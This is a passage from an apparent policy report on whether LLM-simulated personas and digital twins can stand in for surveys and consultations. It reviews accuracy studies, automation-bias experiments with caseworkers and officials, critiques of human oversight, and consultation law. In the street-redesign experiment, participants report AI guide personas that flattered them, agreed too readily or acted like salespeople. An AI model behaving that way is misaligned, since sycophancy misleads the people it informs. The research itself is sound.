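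All six models could name the real panel's recommendation when the researchers asked them directly, without a persona, so the mismatch was not simply due to missing information. To test whether this information was distorting the results, the researchers also ran the simulation with an invented name for the plant, but no model's results came more than 2 points closer to the real panel's.

The personas did better on differences between groups than they had on the eight policies. Where two groups in the real survey differed by more than 5 points, the models identified the more favourable group in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. Giving the models each person's party probably helped, since Korean parties disagree about nuclear power. Even so, the estimates of support within groups were off by 10 to 32 points on average.

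Another experiment suggests why the simulated discussions differed so much from real ones. The researchers showed each persona an argument against its position and varied only the stated source. Among GPT-6-sol's personas, 75% switched sides when the prompt named no source, 18% when it attributed the argument to another participant, and 93% when it presented the argument as the persona's own last statement.

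The real session had expert presentations, moderators and time for questions, while the personas had two short summaries and three rounds of text. A richer simulation might come closer to the real result. The researchers also couldn't compare how individuals changed their minds, because the organisers released individual answers only for the first survey. The panel's total stayed steady, but some people may have moved in opposite directions.

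### Which groups simulations misjudge

In September 2026, Pew Research Center, which surveys Americans on politics and society, published its own comparison of digital twins with high-quality polls. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the twins estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. The synthetic respondents also exaggerated differences between demographic groups and nearly all gave the same answer to some questions, according to the study's chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*.

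Flattening means giving nearly everyone in a group the same typical answer, which removes the variety of views within the group. It often comes with exaggerated differences between groups. In the invented city, the real gap in support between the centre and the suburbs was 35 points. When every persona gave its area's most common answer, the gap grew to 100 points and no dissenters remained.

Some simulations err in the other direction. Morris and colleagues found that theirs pulled Democrats and Republicans towards an even split. Its average error was 6.6 points for the whole population, but 13.8 for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans. The simulation made Democrats too conservative and Republicans too liberal, and these errors partly cancelled out in the total, so a city that checked only the total would not see how large they were.

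*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada, on subjects from health to crime. The models understated or exaggerated the differences between groups, depending on the topic, and rarely identified which groups differed most. Assigning every group the survey's overall average would have been more accurate than using the models' estimates.

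In the road-charge example, that would mean reporting 42% support in both areas, which would be 13 points too low for the centre and 22 too high for the suburbs. According to Ratto, the models' separate answers for each group were on average worse than such crude estimates. The models' answers were least accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

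This weakens one of the better arguments for simulation. A model is most likely to get wrong the views of people such as low-paid shift workers, whom an official might reasonably want to simulate because they seldom have time for an evening consultation meeting. Real polls also struggle to capture these views. Morris and colleagues note that only 0.5% to 2% of Americans answer a pollster's calls and texts and complete an interview. A sample may include only a few dozen members of a small group, but they can at least correct an official's assumptions.

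Nearly all these tests used American respondents, so officials in places like Singapore or Nagano have little evidence about their own publics. The KAIST study is the main exception, and its results don't suggest that Koreans are especially hard to simulate. When Jang and colleagues ran 256 American personas on five questions from Pew surveys, GPT-6-sol's average gap was 33 points, slightly larger than in Korea. Gudiño and colleagues got better results in Brazil, but with models that had learned from Brazilians' own choices.

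### Twins of real people

The polling company YouGov published a test with more favourable results in November 2026. It compared 693 members of its panel, whose identities it had checked, with their AI twins. Twins that drew on members' past ratings of more than 4,000 things came within one point of the member's answer, on a five-point scale, 90% of the time. Twins with only profile data did so 78% of the time. The twins that used past ratings also reached 90% on a topic that was new to them.

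Counting a simulated answer as correct if it falls within one point of the real one on a five-point scale is a lenient standard. Suppose the scale runs from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", with "neither" in the middle. A program that always answered "neither" would be marked correct for everyone except people who chose either end. If residents' answers were spread evenly over the scale, it would score 60% without using any information about them.

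YouGov's twins matched their human counterparts' answers exactly 58% of the time and were one point off in another 32% of cases. If all of those misses turned "neither" into "tend to support", the simulation would overstate support for the road charge by 32 points and still score 90% for answers within one point. In practice, misses in opposite directions would partly cancel. People also change their own answers when asked again, so it would be unfair to compare the 58% with 100%. YouGov's report accounts for this by estimating a ceiling.

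*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, a study from Columbia Business School, gives another reason for caution about high scores. According to InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian technology site that reported the published results, the researchers used the Twin-2K-500 data to build twins of 1,784 people with GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. The twins and the real people then answered 164 new questions on subjects such as fake news and job applications. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' accuracy was 0.748, only slightly above the 0.746 scored by a model given just 14 demographic facts about each person. A model given no information about them scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

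Most of the twins' advantage over chance came from predicting what people in general would answer. The file on each person, about 128,000 characters long, added very little. The correlation between twin and person was about 0.20, compared with 0.15 for twins given only demographics. The twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate views.

YouGov's twins seem to have gained much more from personal data, since their score rose from 78% to 90%. The two studies used different models, data, questions and scoring, so it's hard to say which is the better guide for a city. A supplier offering twins to a city should also report the score of a version given no data about the residents, because a score of 90% alone doesn't show how much that data helped.

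### Predicting experiments

Some of the best evidence in favour of simulation comes from a study by Ashokkumar and colleagues, published in *Nature* in August 2026, which tested whether language models can predict the results of experiments. In the 2024 working paper, they had GPT-4 simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. The model did just as well on experiments that were unpublished when its training ended, so memory can't explain its accuracy.

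Predicting an effect can be easier than predicting a level of support. Suppose the city wants to know whether adding a sentence that says the money will go to buses makes the charge more popular. Support among the personas might be 62% without the sentence and 70% with it, while the true figures are 42% and 50%. Both simulated percentages are 20 points too high, but the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so the simulated effect of 8 points is correct.

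This works only if the error is the same in both versions, but it often differs, and simulated effects tend to be larger than real ones. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* reports that the twins built from Twin-2K-500 reproduced only about half of the effects their makers tested. A simulation can therefore help a city choose which of ten messages to test on residents, but the city still has to test them.

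### Fourteen Senate races

An election held after a simulation ends is a fair test of it, because the result cannot be in the model's training data. For its study of the 2026 midterms, Verasight created 1,000 personas in each of 14 states with a competitive Senate race and used GPT-6-sol to estimate how each persona would vote. It fixed the forecasts five weeks before election day and compared them with polling averages from the same date.

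The simulation missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for the polls. Verasight calculated these figures as root-mean-square errors, which give large misses more weight. The simulation overstated the Republicans' margin by 5.7 points on average, and the polls overstated it by 3.8. The simulation predicted the correct winner in nine races, and the polls did so in ten.

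Verasight answers the question in its title with "No", and the polls did better on every one of these measures. But an advocate of simulation could point out that the polls also had a bad year and called only one more winner in 14 races, which makes the simulation's result respectable for a cheap method.

This result would be harder to repeat for a road charge. Verasight matched its personas to each state's 2024 vote and to Pew's latest figures on party loyalty, so the data from real voters already contained much of the answer. The simulation was weakest for young people, independents and those who had not voted in 2024, whose party ties are less useful for predicting their answers. A city introducing its first charge has no earlier vote on the subject to use, and opinions may not follow party lines.

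The researchers' earlier work gives a better idea of how well simulation works without such help. Morris and colleagues built the best system they could, using 1,000 personas based on census records and on attitudes from about 15,000 real interviews. It came within 2.1 points on approval of Trump and 1.8 on which party people would support for Congress. It missed by 11.0 points on the federal budget and by 12.8 on whether people had heard about recent events in Venezuela, which happened after the model was trained.

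They had also tried a planning question with a simpler system and an older model, asking whether people would rather limit local zoning rules so that builders could put up more homes, or leave the rules unchanged. The simulation put the wrong side in the lead, overstated support for both, and produced almost no "don't know" answers. Better models may have improved on this since, but this kind of mistake would matter most to the director of transport.

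There are commercial interests on both sides of this evidence. Verasight sells surveys of real people, and its result supports its business. YouGov sells Parallax, a product in which AI twins answer questions within seconds and live panellists can check the results. YouGov says the twins draw on data from its panel of more than 30 million members, so it also has good reason to argue that twins need real data from people. Research Live's *Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study* reports another favourable comparison, in which a synthetic audience gave results consistent with human panels on most tests. That description comes from Ben Warner, co-founder of the company Electric Twin, who recommends the approach for "exploratory and iterative audience research", a narrower claim than the headline's.

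### Why more personas don't help

Buying 20,000 personas instead of 2,000 would shrink only the calculated margin of error, which at its widest is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n),

where n is the number of respondents. The margin would fall from 2.2 points to 0.7.

The formula covers sampling error, the error due to chance in who is sampled. It leaves out model error, which arises when the model represents the population inaccurately. If a language model overestimates suburban support for the charge, adding more suburban personas will not correct the overestimate. When Morris and colleagues went from 500 personas to 5,000, their average error fell from 6.8 points to 6.7.

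Repeating the simulation would not reveal the problem either. *Consistently Wrong* (2026), on the German research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, describes a study in which Steffen Jahn and three colleagues ran a survey on plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with real people and with personas from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The synthetic samples could come to reproduce their own earlier results very well without reproducing people's results equally well. If the city's supplier ran its 2,000 personas again and still got 62%, the director might well feel reassured, but the result would show only that the software was stable.

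If the simulation that produced the 62% were as accurate as the best one on presidential approval, real support would probably be around 60% to 64%. If its error were like GPT-6-sol's on the Korean policies, real support could be as low as 31% or as high as 93%. The supplier can't tell the director which case applies unless somebody has compared its personas with real residents on similar questions.

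### Uses that the tests support

The case for personas is strongest when officials want arguments rather than percentages. GovTech Singapore wants officers to use Echo this way. In the KAIST discussions, GPT-6-sol's personas each gave about two distinct reasons in their first turn and about four by the end, and 76% of them gave reasons for both sides. In YouGov's test, 75% of panellists said their twins' open answers described their views.

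The evidence is incomplete even for this purpose. Jang and colleagues had surveys of opinions but no record of the arguments Koreans actually make, so they couldn't check whether the personas had missed any. A city could check this at little cost by comparing residents' letters from an old consultation, such as one on parking fees, with the objections that personas raise.

Simulation can also help with drafts. The transport department could use personas to find a confusing question before it pays for a survey, or to choose which three of ten explanations of the charge to show residents. A mistake at this stage does little harm, because real people see the result before anyone relies on it.

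The tests do not support putting "62% in favour" on the first page of a briefing about a new charge, giving a separate figure for low-paid shift workers, or forecasting what residents would think after a public debate. A survey of 400 randomly chosen adults would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 5 percentage points, narrow enough to tell 62% from 42%.

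## Experiments with officials and citizens

If the analyst puts the 62% in the briefing anyway, the director of transport is the last person who can question it before it shapes the plan. The closest evidence on whether she would question it comes from experiments in which officials and other professionals received advice from software. Nearly all of them concern individual cases, such as a benefit claim or a patient, so applying their results to a plan takes some guesswork.

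### Caseworkers and a chatbot

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles, who had about four years' experience on average. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP, the American programme that helps low-income households buy food. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had prepared correct and incorrect suggestions so they could set how often each caseworker's chatbot was right, from 53% to 100%.

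Caseworkers who worked alone got 49% of the questions right, and those with a chatbot averaged 70%. Even the least accurate chatbots, which were right 53% to 73% of the time, raised caseworkers' accuracy by 8 percentage points.

The results are less encouraging on whether caseworkers catch errors. The researchers measured the effect of a wrong suggestion on 35 questions where some caseworkers saw one. The control group got 38% of these questions right. A correct suggestion raised that to 73%, and an incorrect one lowered it by 18 percentage points. The drop was largest on easy questions, which most of the control group could answer unaided. A wrong suggestion cut accuracy on those by about two-thirds.

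These two effects give a rough idea of how good advice has to be before it helps. If p is the share of suggestions that are correct, the gains and losses balance when

35 × p = 18 × (1 − p), so p ≈ 0.34.

On questions like these, a chatbot would improve caseworkers' answers if it was right more than about a third of the time. This assumes that caseworkers follow a poor chatbot as readily as a good one, and they seem to have done so. They reported following about 70% of suggestions, with no significant difference between good and bad chatbots. Their estimates of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04).

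Caseworkers also rejected good advice. With chatbots that were right at least 96% of the time, they averaged 76% accuracy, although they could have matched the chatbots by copying every suggestion. The number of times an official overrules the software is a poor measure of how many errors she catches, though overruling it often may make her look independent.

The test was quite unlike a director's working day. Caseworkers spent about 37 seconds on a typical question, with or without a chatbot, and 37% of them failed an attention check. The director has more time and can call the supplier. But SNAP has written rules, and Gosciak and colleagues suggest that chatbots should quote policy documents word for word so that caseworkers can verify an answer, whereas the director has no manual for checking whether a persona's opinion of the road charge is right.

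Caseworkers can also stop using a chatbot. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a 14-week pilot of an assistive chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles, in which use tended to decline. A director can't avoid a simulation's figure in the same way once it is on the first page of her briefing.

AI advice may also make people less willing to say they don't know. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports an experiment by Valerio Capraro and colleagues from French and Italian universities. With AI advice available, the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%. Accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, while confidence rose from 30% to 76%, and financial incentives barely helped. The participants weren't officials, and the AI advice they trusted was wrong, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show what good advice would do. The drop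 in "I don't know" answers is more worrying for the director, because that is the honest answer until somebody has asked the residents.

### Advice that fits what officials already think

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, warns that civil servants who use AI to research and design policy may develop automation bias and selective adherence. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's advice even when other information shows it to be wrong. Selective adherence means following advice only when it fits a stereotype or an existing belief. The OECD presents this as a risk that needs research, not as something that researchers have observed in policy teams.

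Two experiments about teachers looked for these biases. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that contradicted other evidence. They were no more likely to defer to the algorithm than to the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. In the second experiment, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of low performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and the source of the prediction again made no significant difference.

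The experiments tested different things, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the caseworkers' deference to bad suggestions. The participants judging teachers could see the contradictory evidence, whereas the caseworkers had only their own uncertain knowledge to set against the chatbot. No caseworkers got suggestions from a human colleague, so they might have followed those just as readily. If seeing the contradictory evidence made the difference, a briefing should print such evidence beside the simulated figure. For the road charge, that could be a poll from a similar city or a summary of earlier letters about parking fees.

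Professional intuition can influence how officials treat advice, much as stereotypes do. In an experiment described in *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a crime prediction system. They trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional judgement. Explaining the recommendations had no effect on trust. *‘Just like I thought’* concludes that officers may use their discretion to correct some faulty advice, but that fair advice can't be relied on to overcome their biases.

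A director who has wanted a road charge for years would probably believe a simulation that showed 62% support. If the supplier reported 38% instead, she might ask which language model it used and whether anyone had validated the personas. She should ask those questions about either figure. One way to make her do so would be to decide, before anyone sees the result, which tests the simulation must pass.

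### Green's case against relying on oversight

Many governments allow officials to use algorithms on condition that a person oversees the decision. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 such policies from around the world, including laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, 14 emphasise the official's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining the term precisely.

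Green first argues that people can't do the job these policies give them. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. When American judges depart from the advice of risk-assessment tools, they often do so to detain defendants whom the tool recommended releasing, and in several studies they were harsher on Black defendants than on others with the same score. Explanations of how an algorithm reached its result sometimes increased people's trust in wrong advice. Green also finds it awkward that agencies adopt algorithms because they expect them to predict better than staff do, then ask the same staff to check the predictions.

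Second, an oversight rule can do harm by reassuring policymakers and the public about tools they might otherwise have rejected. In a 2016 case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score when sentencing, provided that the score did not determine the sentence. Green calls this circular. Judges have no reason to look at a score that never changes a sentence, but if it does change some, the court has to trust the score or trust judges to notice when it is wrong. A city could get into the same position if it told its council that a simulation was accurate enough to pay for and later, under criticism, said it was only one input.

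Green proposes earlier scrutiny. An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and give evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. It could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved this justification. For the road charge, the council would discuss whether personas are a sensible way to learn residents' opinions before a supplier had produced any percentage.

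Most of Green's evidence comes from decisions about individuals by people such as judges and police officers, and much of it predates modern chatbots. A transport director preparing a plan has months rather than minutes, and has staff who can check the simulation's results. That ought to help, but only if they have something to check the results against.

### Evidence that review can work

Some staff do catch errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that predicts whether a child will be removed from home and helps child welfare workers choose which reports to investigate. It found that staff were able to override many of the tool's erroneous scores. Green cites this finding as an exception to the general pattern.

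According to earlier research summarised in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, complex tasks and time pressure may increase people's reliance on decision support, while social accountability reduces automation bias. A director who expects the council to question her later about the 62% may therefore read the supplier's report more carefully before making a decision than one who expects no questions.

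Green accepts that people use an algorithm better if they have to commit to a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. Before opening the supplier's report, the director could write down how many residents she expects to favour the charge, and why. If her estimate were far from the 62%, she would at least know that one of the two figures needs explaining.

But advice can still strongly influence people who have committed to a first answer. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, health workers at two Nigerian clinics drafted a care plan for each patient, received feedback from a language model and could then revise the plan. They changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients and were highly satisfied with the recommendations. These results don't show whether the patients got better care, so the researchers had physicians at the clinics assess and treat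 the same patients, without knowing which plan had used the model, and ran laboratory tests for common conditions.

Green's first claim is too strong if it means that people can never provide useful oversight. The second is more convincing, because a rule that only requires a person to make the decision is no evidence that the person will notice a mistake. A city could test whether its officials notice mistakes, much as Gosciak and colleagues did with caseworkers. It could have a supplier simulate residents' answers to questions from a past survey, then give officials briefings with the simulated figures, some close to the real ones and some far off. If the officials questioned the accurate figures as often as the inaccurate ones, the city would know not to rely on their review.

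### Why a simulated public is harder to review than a case file

An official who reviews a refused parking permit can check whether the resident lives at the address and whether the rules cover her car. The case has a right answer, or at least a small range of defensible ones. If the official gets it wrong, the resident has good reason to complain, which gives the official feedback.

The director could easily confuse two questions when she reads the 62% figure. The first, how many residents favour the charge, is factual, but she can't answer it by reading the supplier's report more closely. She needs a survey of real residents, and if she has one, she hardly needs the simulated percentage. The second, whether the city should introduce the charge, is partly political. Gosciak and her co-authors scored the caseworkers against an answer key, but an experimenter couldn't score the director this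 way because no such key exists for her question.

The other difficulty is getting feedback on whether the simulation was right. The clinics in Nigeria could get laboratory results for individual patients, but a road charge might take years to introduce, and by then residents may have changed their minds because of a campaign, a new bus route or their own experience of the charge. A poll at that point would measure opinion about a working scheme, not the opinion the personas were supposed to predict. If the director abandons the plan because of the simulation, nobody may ever find out whether residents would have liked it. The only way to get a clean comparison is to survey residents at about the time of the simulation, using the same wording.

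Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, try to help users who have no correct answer to compare with a model's recommendation. They run four tiers of tests on the model's behaviour, then categorise the recommendation by how widely it is supported. The resulting "reliance certificate" contains information that the model's own statement of confidence does not. A similar certificate could show the director if a small change in the question would turn 62% support into 45%. It would not show that 62% is right, because a stable answer can still be wrong.

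### Whether citizens accept AI in public decisions

People affected by a government plan may care who or what influenced it. In a 2020 German experiment, Starke and Lünich compared citizens' views of AI and human decision-makers in public administration. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports that participants saw AI as less legitimate overall. They objected less when AI supported human decision-makers than when it replaced them, and consistently saw decisions made by AI alone as illegitimate.

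On that evidence, a city would benefit from emphasising that the director made the decision, but Green's criticism applies to this reassurance. Citizens in a survey experiment respond only to a description, and "AI supports the official" describes both a director who checks the simulation against a poll and one who signs after skimming the first page. The experiment shows that people prefer human control, but not whether they would still accept the decision after learning that the official had exercised little of it.

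The same review describes research in which general information about AI ethics had little effect on citizens' trust or support for a policy. Existing trust in government or in AI, and concerns about privacy, were better predictors. A 2024 Portuguese survey identified transparency and strong regulation as the most important factors in building trust. A city could be transparent by publishing the personas, the prompts and the validation results, but residents might not trust it more if they learned that nobody had validated the 62% figure.

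AI can also put people off taking part. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) found that respondents were less willing to join a discussion that used AI than one run by people, and expected it to be of lower quality. It calls this an "AI penalty" and warns of a new divide in participation if people who are sceptical about AI stay away. In a consultation on a road charge, their absence would matter even if their views on traffic were typical, because the city would miss their views on how it uses technology.

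*Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* contrasts its results with those of Tessler and colleagues (2024), who found that people were open to AI-enabled deliberation and more satisfied with AI than with human facilitation. Both findings can be true, because most people who receive an invitation have never tried an AI-assisted discussion and are judging the idea, while participants in the 2024 study had experienced one. But people have to accept the invitation before a good experience can change their minds, which is a problem for organisers.

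### How people respond to being predicted

Most of this research covers AI as an adviser or moderator. Simulation is different because the software speaks in the citizen's place. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Oxford, comes closest to testing this. It reports an experiment with 181 online workers on three subjects related to work, including the minimum wage.

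An AI interviewed some participants for about 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. A language model then read each transcript and predicted, on a scale from 0 to 100, how strongly that person would support a proposal, such as a $30-an-hour federal minimum wage. Participants could see where the model had placed them on a chart of the whole group, click "Disagree with prediction?" and correct the prediction. They could also open other people's profiles and listen to excerpts from their interviews. At the end, everyone learned of a decision that went against what they had said they wanted.

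Participants who used the chart saw the decisions as more legitimate than those who didn't, and reported more trust and a better understanding of other people's views. The chart did not consistently make them more curious about others or more willing to engage with them, partly because it sometimes drew attention to divisions.

This result is hopeful for anyone who wants to use prediction openly, but it gives little support to the invented city's approach. The predictions came from real interviews, and participants could see and dispute them. Residents of the invented city could not have corrected their personas, because no persona was based on an individual resident. The chart also contained recordings of real people, which may explain most of the result. Fulay and colleagues did not compare it with a version that had only predictions, so the experiment doesn't show how people feel about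 the predictions themselves.

*Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) asked crowd workers about their own digital twins. About 61% said the twin's recommendations often matched their choices, and 1% said they always did. But only 6% would fully trust a twin to make decisions for them. Another 42% would trust it with some decisions but preferred oversight, 27% would trust it only with minor ones, and 25% would not trust it with any.

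Crowd workers are paid for online tasks, so a twin that answers surveys could save them time or compete with them, which isn't true of most residents. The question was also about delegating decisions, whereas a city would use a twin's opinion as information. Still, many of these workers wanted to keep the final say even though they thought their twins were usually right, so more accurate twins might not change their minds.

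### A street redesign in an online experiment

Cities can also use AI to talk to citizens instead of imitating them. *Beyond the Townhall* (Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a plan to add bike lanes, benches and greenery to a street and remove some of its parking. The researchers, from the University of Konstanz and ETH Zurich, adapted the plan from a real project in Lausanne. Their 200 participants were paid online workers who played citizens of a fictional city, and 64.5% of them lived in the United Kingdom.

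About half the participants learned about the plan from text and pictures, as on an ordinary city website. The rest got the same facts through narrated 360-degree video. Everyone could then talk to two AI personas, which acted as guides, not as simulated residents. Flo answered factual questions, and Gustavo asked participants for their views and brought up trade-offs. Afterwards, participants voted on the plan and could send comments to the city.

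The conversations exposed a gap in the city's material. The information shown to participants followed Lausanne's official documents, which gave neither the cost nor the construction timetable. Flo had this information but gave it only to people who asked. Of the participants, 36% asked about the cost and 15% about how long the work would take. Hausladen and colleagues point out that a simulated audience might have suggested the same questions, but could not have shown how many people needed the answers. An official who uses personas only to collect likely objections faces the same limit, since she may get a good list without knowing how many residents each objection matters to.

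A guide can influence opinion as well as reveal it. About 53% of participants had high trust in what the guides told them. Some found the guides neutral, but others described them as biased in favour of the project, and one compared them to a "salesperson". Eight complained, unprompted, that the guides agreed too readily or flattered them. The format of the information also had an effect. Of the participants who watched the video, 68% sent the city positive comments, compared with 53% of those who read the text. A city that used such tools before a consultation would have to consider how much they had contributed to the support it recorded.

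In the video group, 97% of participants approved of the redesign, as did 95% in the other group. In Lausanne, newspaper readers who commented online on the real project were mostly hostile. The researchers think the design of comment sections may explain part of the difference, which is plausible because angry people have more reason to post. But the participants also had nothing at stake, since they would never have to look for parking or run a shop on that street. We can't infer from either the approval rates or the comments what share of Lausanne's residents support the plan.

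The comparison between video and text is more trustworthy than the approval figure. Neither group had a stake in the street, and participants were randomly assigned to video or text, so the difference in their comments probably comes from the format. The size of that difference could change among people who would lose their parking spaces. Similarly, experiments on whether citizens accept AI in government can show that people prefer one description of a decision to another, but a resident who has just received a bill for a charge she opposed may react quite differently on learning that a simulation helped to justify it.

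Hausladen and colleagues suggest testing more divisive subjects next, including congestion pricing, the invented city's plan. Recruiting drivers who would have to pay would give participants a real stake. Researchers would also need to measure participants again later, because this experiment measured everything in one session. In earlier research on a chatbot that answered questions about ballot measures, people had lost what they learned from it a week later.

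## The duty to consult real people

A resident who opposes the road charge may be able to object without waiting for a bill. Many public bodies have a consultation duty, a legal obligation to seek and consider the views of the public or of affected groups before they decide. The details differ between England, the United States, Canada and the countries that have joined the main treaty on environmental participation. All four sets of rules are older than simulated publics, and the leading rulings on them concern real people, so anyone applying them to personas has to reason from the rules' wording.

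### England

English law has no general duty to consult. A council must consult when a statute requires it, or when the common law does, for example because the council promised residents a say. In either case it has to meet four requirements, known as the Gunning principles after a 1985 case involving the London borough of Brent:

1. The council must consult while its proposal is still at a formative stage.
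2. It must give enough reasons for people to consider the proposal intelligently and respond.
3. It must allow them enough time to do so.
4. It must conscientiously take the responses into account when it finalises the proposal.

The leading example is the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014). Central government had cut the money it gave councils to relieve poorer households of council tax, a local property tax, and told each council to design its own scheme. Haringey had a statutory duty to consult anyone it thought likely to have an interest in its scheme. In its consultation document, Haringey explained that relief would fall and asked how to share the cut among claimants. It didn't mention that it could instead raise council tax, spend less on services or use its reserves.

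All five judges declared the consultation unlawful. Only about 20 of the 1,287 responses mentioned any other way to find the money, which suggested that the alternatives weren't obvious to respondents. Lord Wilson based his judgment on fairness, while Lord Reed relied more on the purpose of this particular statute, which was to let the public take part in the council's decision. People can't do that meaningfully without an outline of the realistic alternatives.

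Moseley, a resident who had taken over the case from an earlier claimant, had previously paid no council tax. Under the new scheme she had to pay 19.8% of the full amount. Although the court ruled in her favour, it refused to order a fresh consultation because that would have been disproportionate. English courts can quash a decision that follows an unfair consultation, but they don't have to, and a ruling may come long after the scheme has started.

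### The United States

American federal agencies make rules through a procedure called notice and comment. Section 553 of the *Administrative Procedure Act* requires an agency to publish a notice of the proposed rule and let "interested persons" submit written data, views or arguments. The agency must consider the relevant material and then publish a short statement of the rule's basis and purpose. Under another section of the Act, a court can set aside a rule if the agency skipped a required procedure.

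The agency doesn't choose who comments. A haulage firm that nobody in the agency had heard of can send in its mileage records, and the agency has to consider them if they are relevant.

The duty has large gaps. It doesn't cover general statements of policy or rules about grants, benefits or contracts, and it doesn't bind a city, whose road charge would fall under state and local law. An agency can also skip public comment for good cause, if it finds that comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. An agency with a simulation might argue that comment was unnecessary because it already knew what people would say. It would then be claiming to know what was in mileage records it had never seen, and it would have to publish its finding with reasons.

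### Environmental plans

The Aarhus Convention, whose members are mostly European and Central Asian countries, gives the public a right to take part in preparing plans that relate to the environment. *Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee 2004-2025* (Schneider and Andrusevych, 2026) collects the findings of the committee that reviews whether members comply. The committee reads "relating to the environment" broadly enough to include plans meant to protect the environment, so a plan to clean up a city's air with a road charge could well qualify.

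Under the Convention, the public authority identifies which members of the public may participate. The committee has found that authorities should use this power to make participation more effective, not to restrict it, which would weigh against a city that identified 2,000 AI personas as its participants. In a case about Ireland's renewable energy plan, the committee found that consulting selected stakeholders can complement public participation but can't replace it. If meeting with real environmental groups isn't enough, simulating residents is unlikely to be enough either.

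Participation has to start early, and people need time to prepare. The committee found two weeks too short for the Irish plan. In a Czech case, the public got seven days to comment on a national investment plan, almost two years after work on it had begun. The speed of simulations, one of their main attractions, doesn't help meet this requirement, because residents need the time to read the plan and work out how it would affect them.

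The authority must also be able to show how it took people's comments into account. Bulgarian officials held six public hearings on a change to a spatial plan and summarised them on one page, with eight lines in total about the comments. The committee found that Bulgaria had failed to show, in a traceable way, how it had taken the comments into account.

The committee isn't a court and can't cancel a plan, so a resident who wants to stop one has to go to her national courts. The committee's findings bind the Convention's members once their joint meeting endorses them, according to Schneider and Andrusevych.

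### Indigenous peoples in Canada

The Canadian duty to consult is owed to particular peoples, not to the public at large. For more than a century, the Haida have claimed title to Haida Gwaii, a group of islands off British Columbia whose cedars they used for canoes, clothing and totem poles. The province repeatedly renewed a licence to log there, and since at least 1994 the Haida had objected to the renewals. In *Haida Nation v. B.C. (Minister of Forests)* (2004), the province argued before the Supreme Court of Canada that it had no legal duty to consult the Haida until they had proved their claim.

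The court disagreed, holding that a government must consult once it knows, or should know, that an Indigenous right may exist and is considering something that could harm it. How much it must consult depends on the strength of the claim and the seriousness of the harm. For a weak claim, the government may only need to give notice, disclose information and discuss any issues raised in reply. For a strong claim and a serious harm, the people affected may be entitled to make submissions, take a formal part in the decision and receive written reasons, but they don't get a veto while the claim is unproven.

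British Columbia also pointed out that it consulted the Haida later, before it issued permits to cut particular areas. The Supreme Court of Canada held that this was too late, because the technical work done under the licence largely determined how much timber the company could take each year. Something similar could happen with the road charge if officials use a simulation to settle the price and the boundary, then consult residents only on details such as where to put the cameras.

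Canadian judges mainly review the process. They can set a decision aside if the government consulted unreasonably or misjudged how serious the claim was. The government can let a company handle parts of the procedure, but it remains legally responsible for the consultation, and would still be responsible if it hired a supplier of personas.

### Personas as consultees

A persona can receive information in the sense that somebody can put the consultation document in its prompt. It may process more of the document than most residents would read, and it can respond within seconds at any length.

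It is harder to say whether a persona can raise something the authority didn't know. It can produce an argument that nobody in the department had thought of, as Singapore's simulated "critical intellectual" did, but it can't supply a fact that is missing from both its prompt and the model's training data. Suppose a dialysis clinic just inside the charging zone moved its first appointments to 5:30 a.m. last month, before the buses start. A patient can tell the city and enclose the appointment letter. A persona might also mention such a clinic, but an official would then have to check whether it existed.

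An official can also conscientiously consider a persona's answer. But no person gave that answer, so nobody can complain that the official misread it, ask what became of it or take the city to court. Unlike a persona, the residents who challenged Haringey had something to lose, because they had to pay more council tax under its scheme.

The Canadian judgment quotes a definition of consultation as "talking together for mutual understanding". The KAIST experiments with Korean personas suggest that talking to a simulated citizen may achieve little of this, because adding one sentence to the prompt stopped nearly all of the personas from changing sides. Any understanding an official reached with such a persona would be with the person who wrote the prompt.

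A personal digital twin comes closer to consultation because it models a real resident, but she may never have heard of the proposal. The twin's answer is a prediction about her. If the city showed it to her and she corrected and submitted it, it would become her own response, written with some help.

### Where no duty applies

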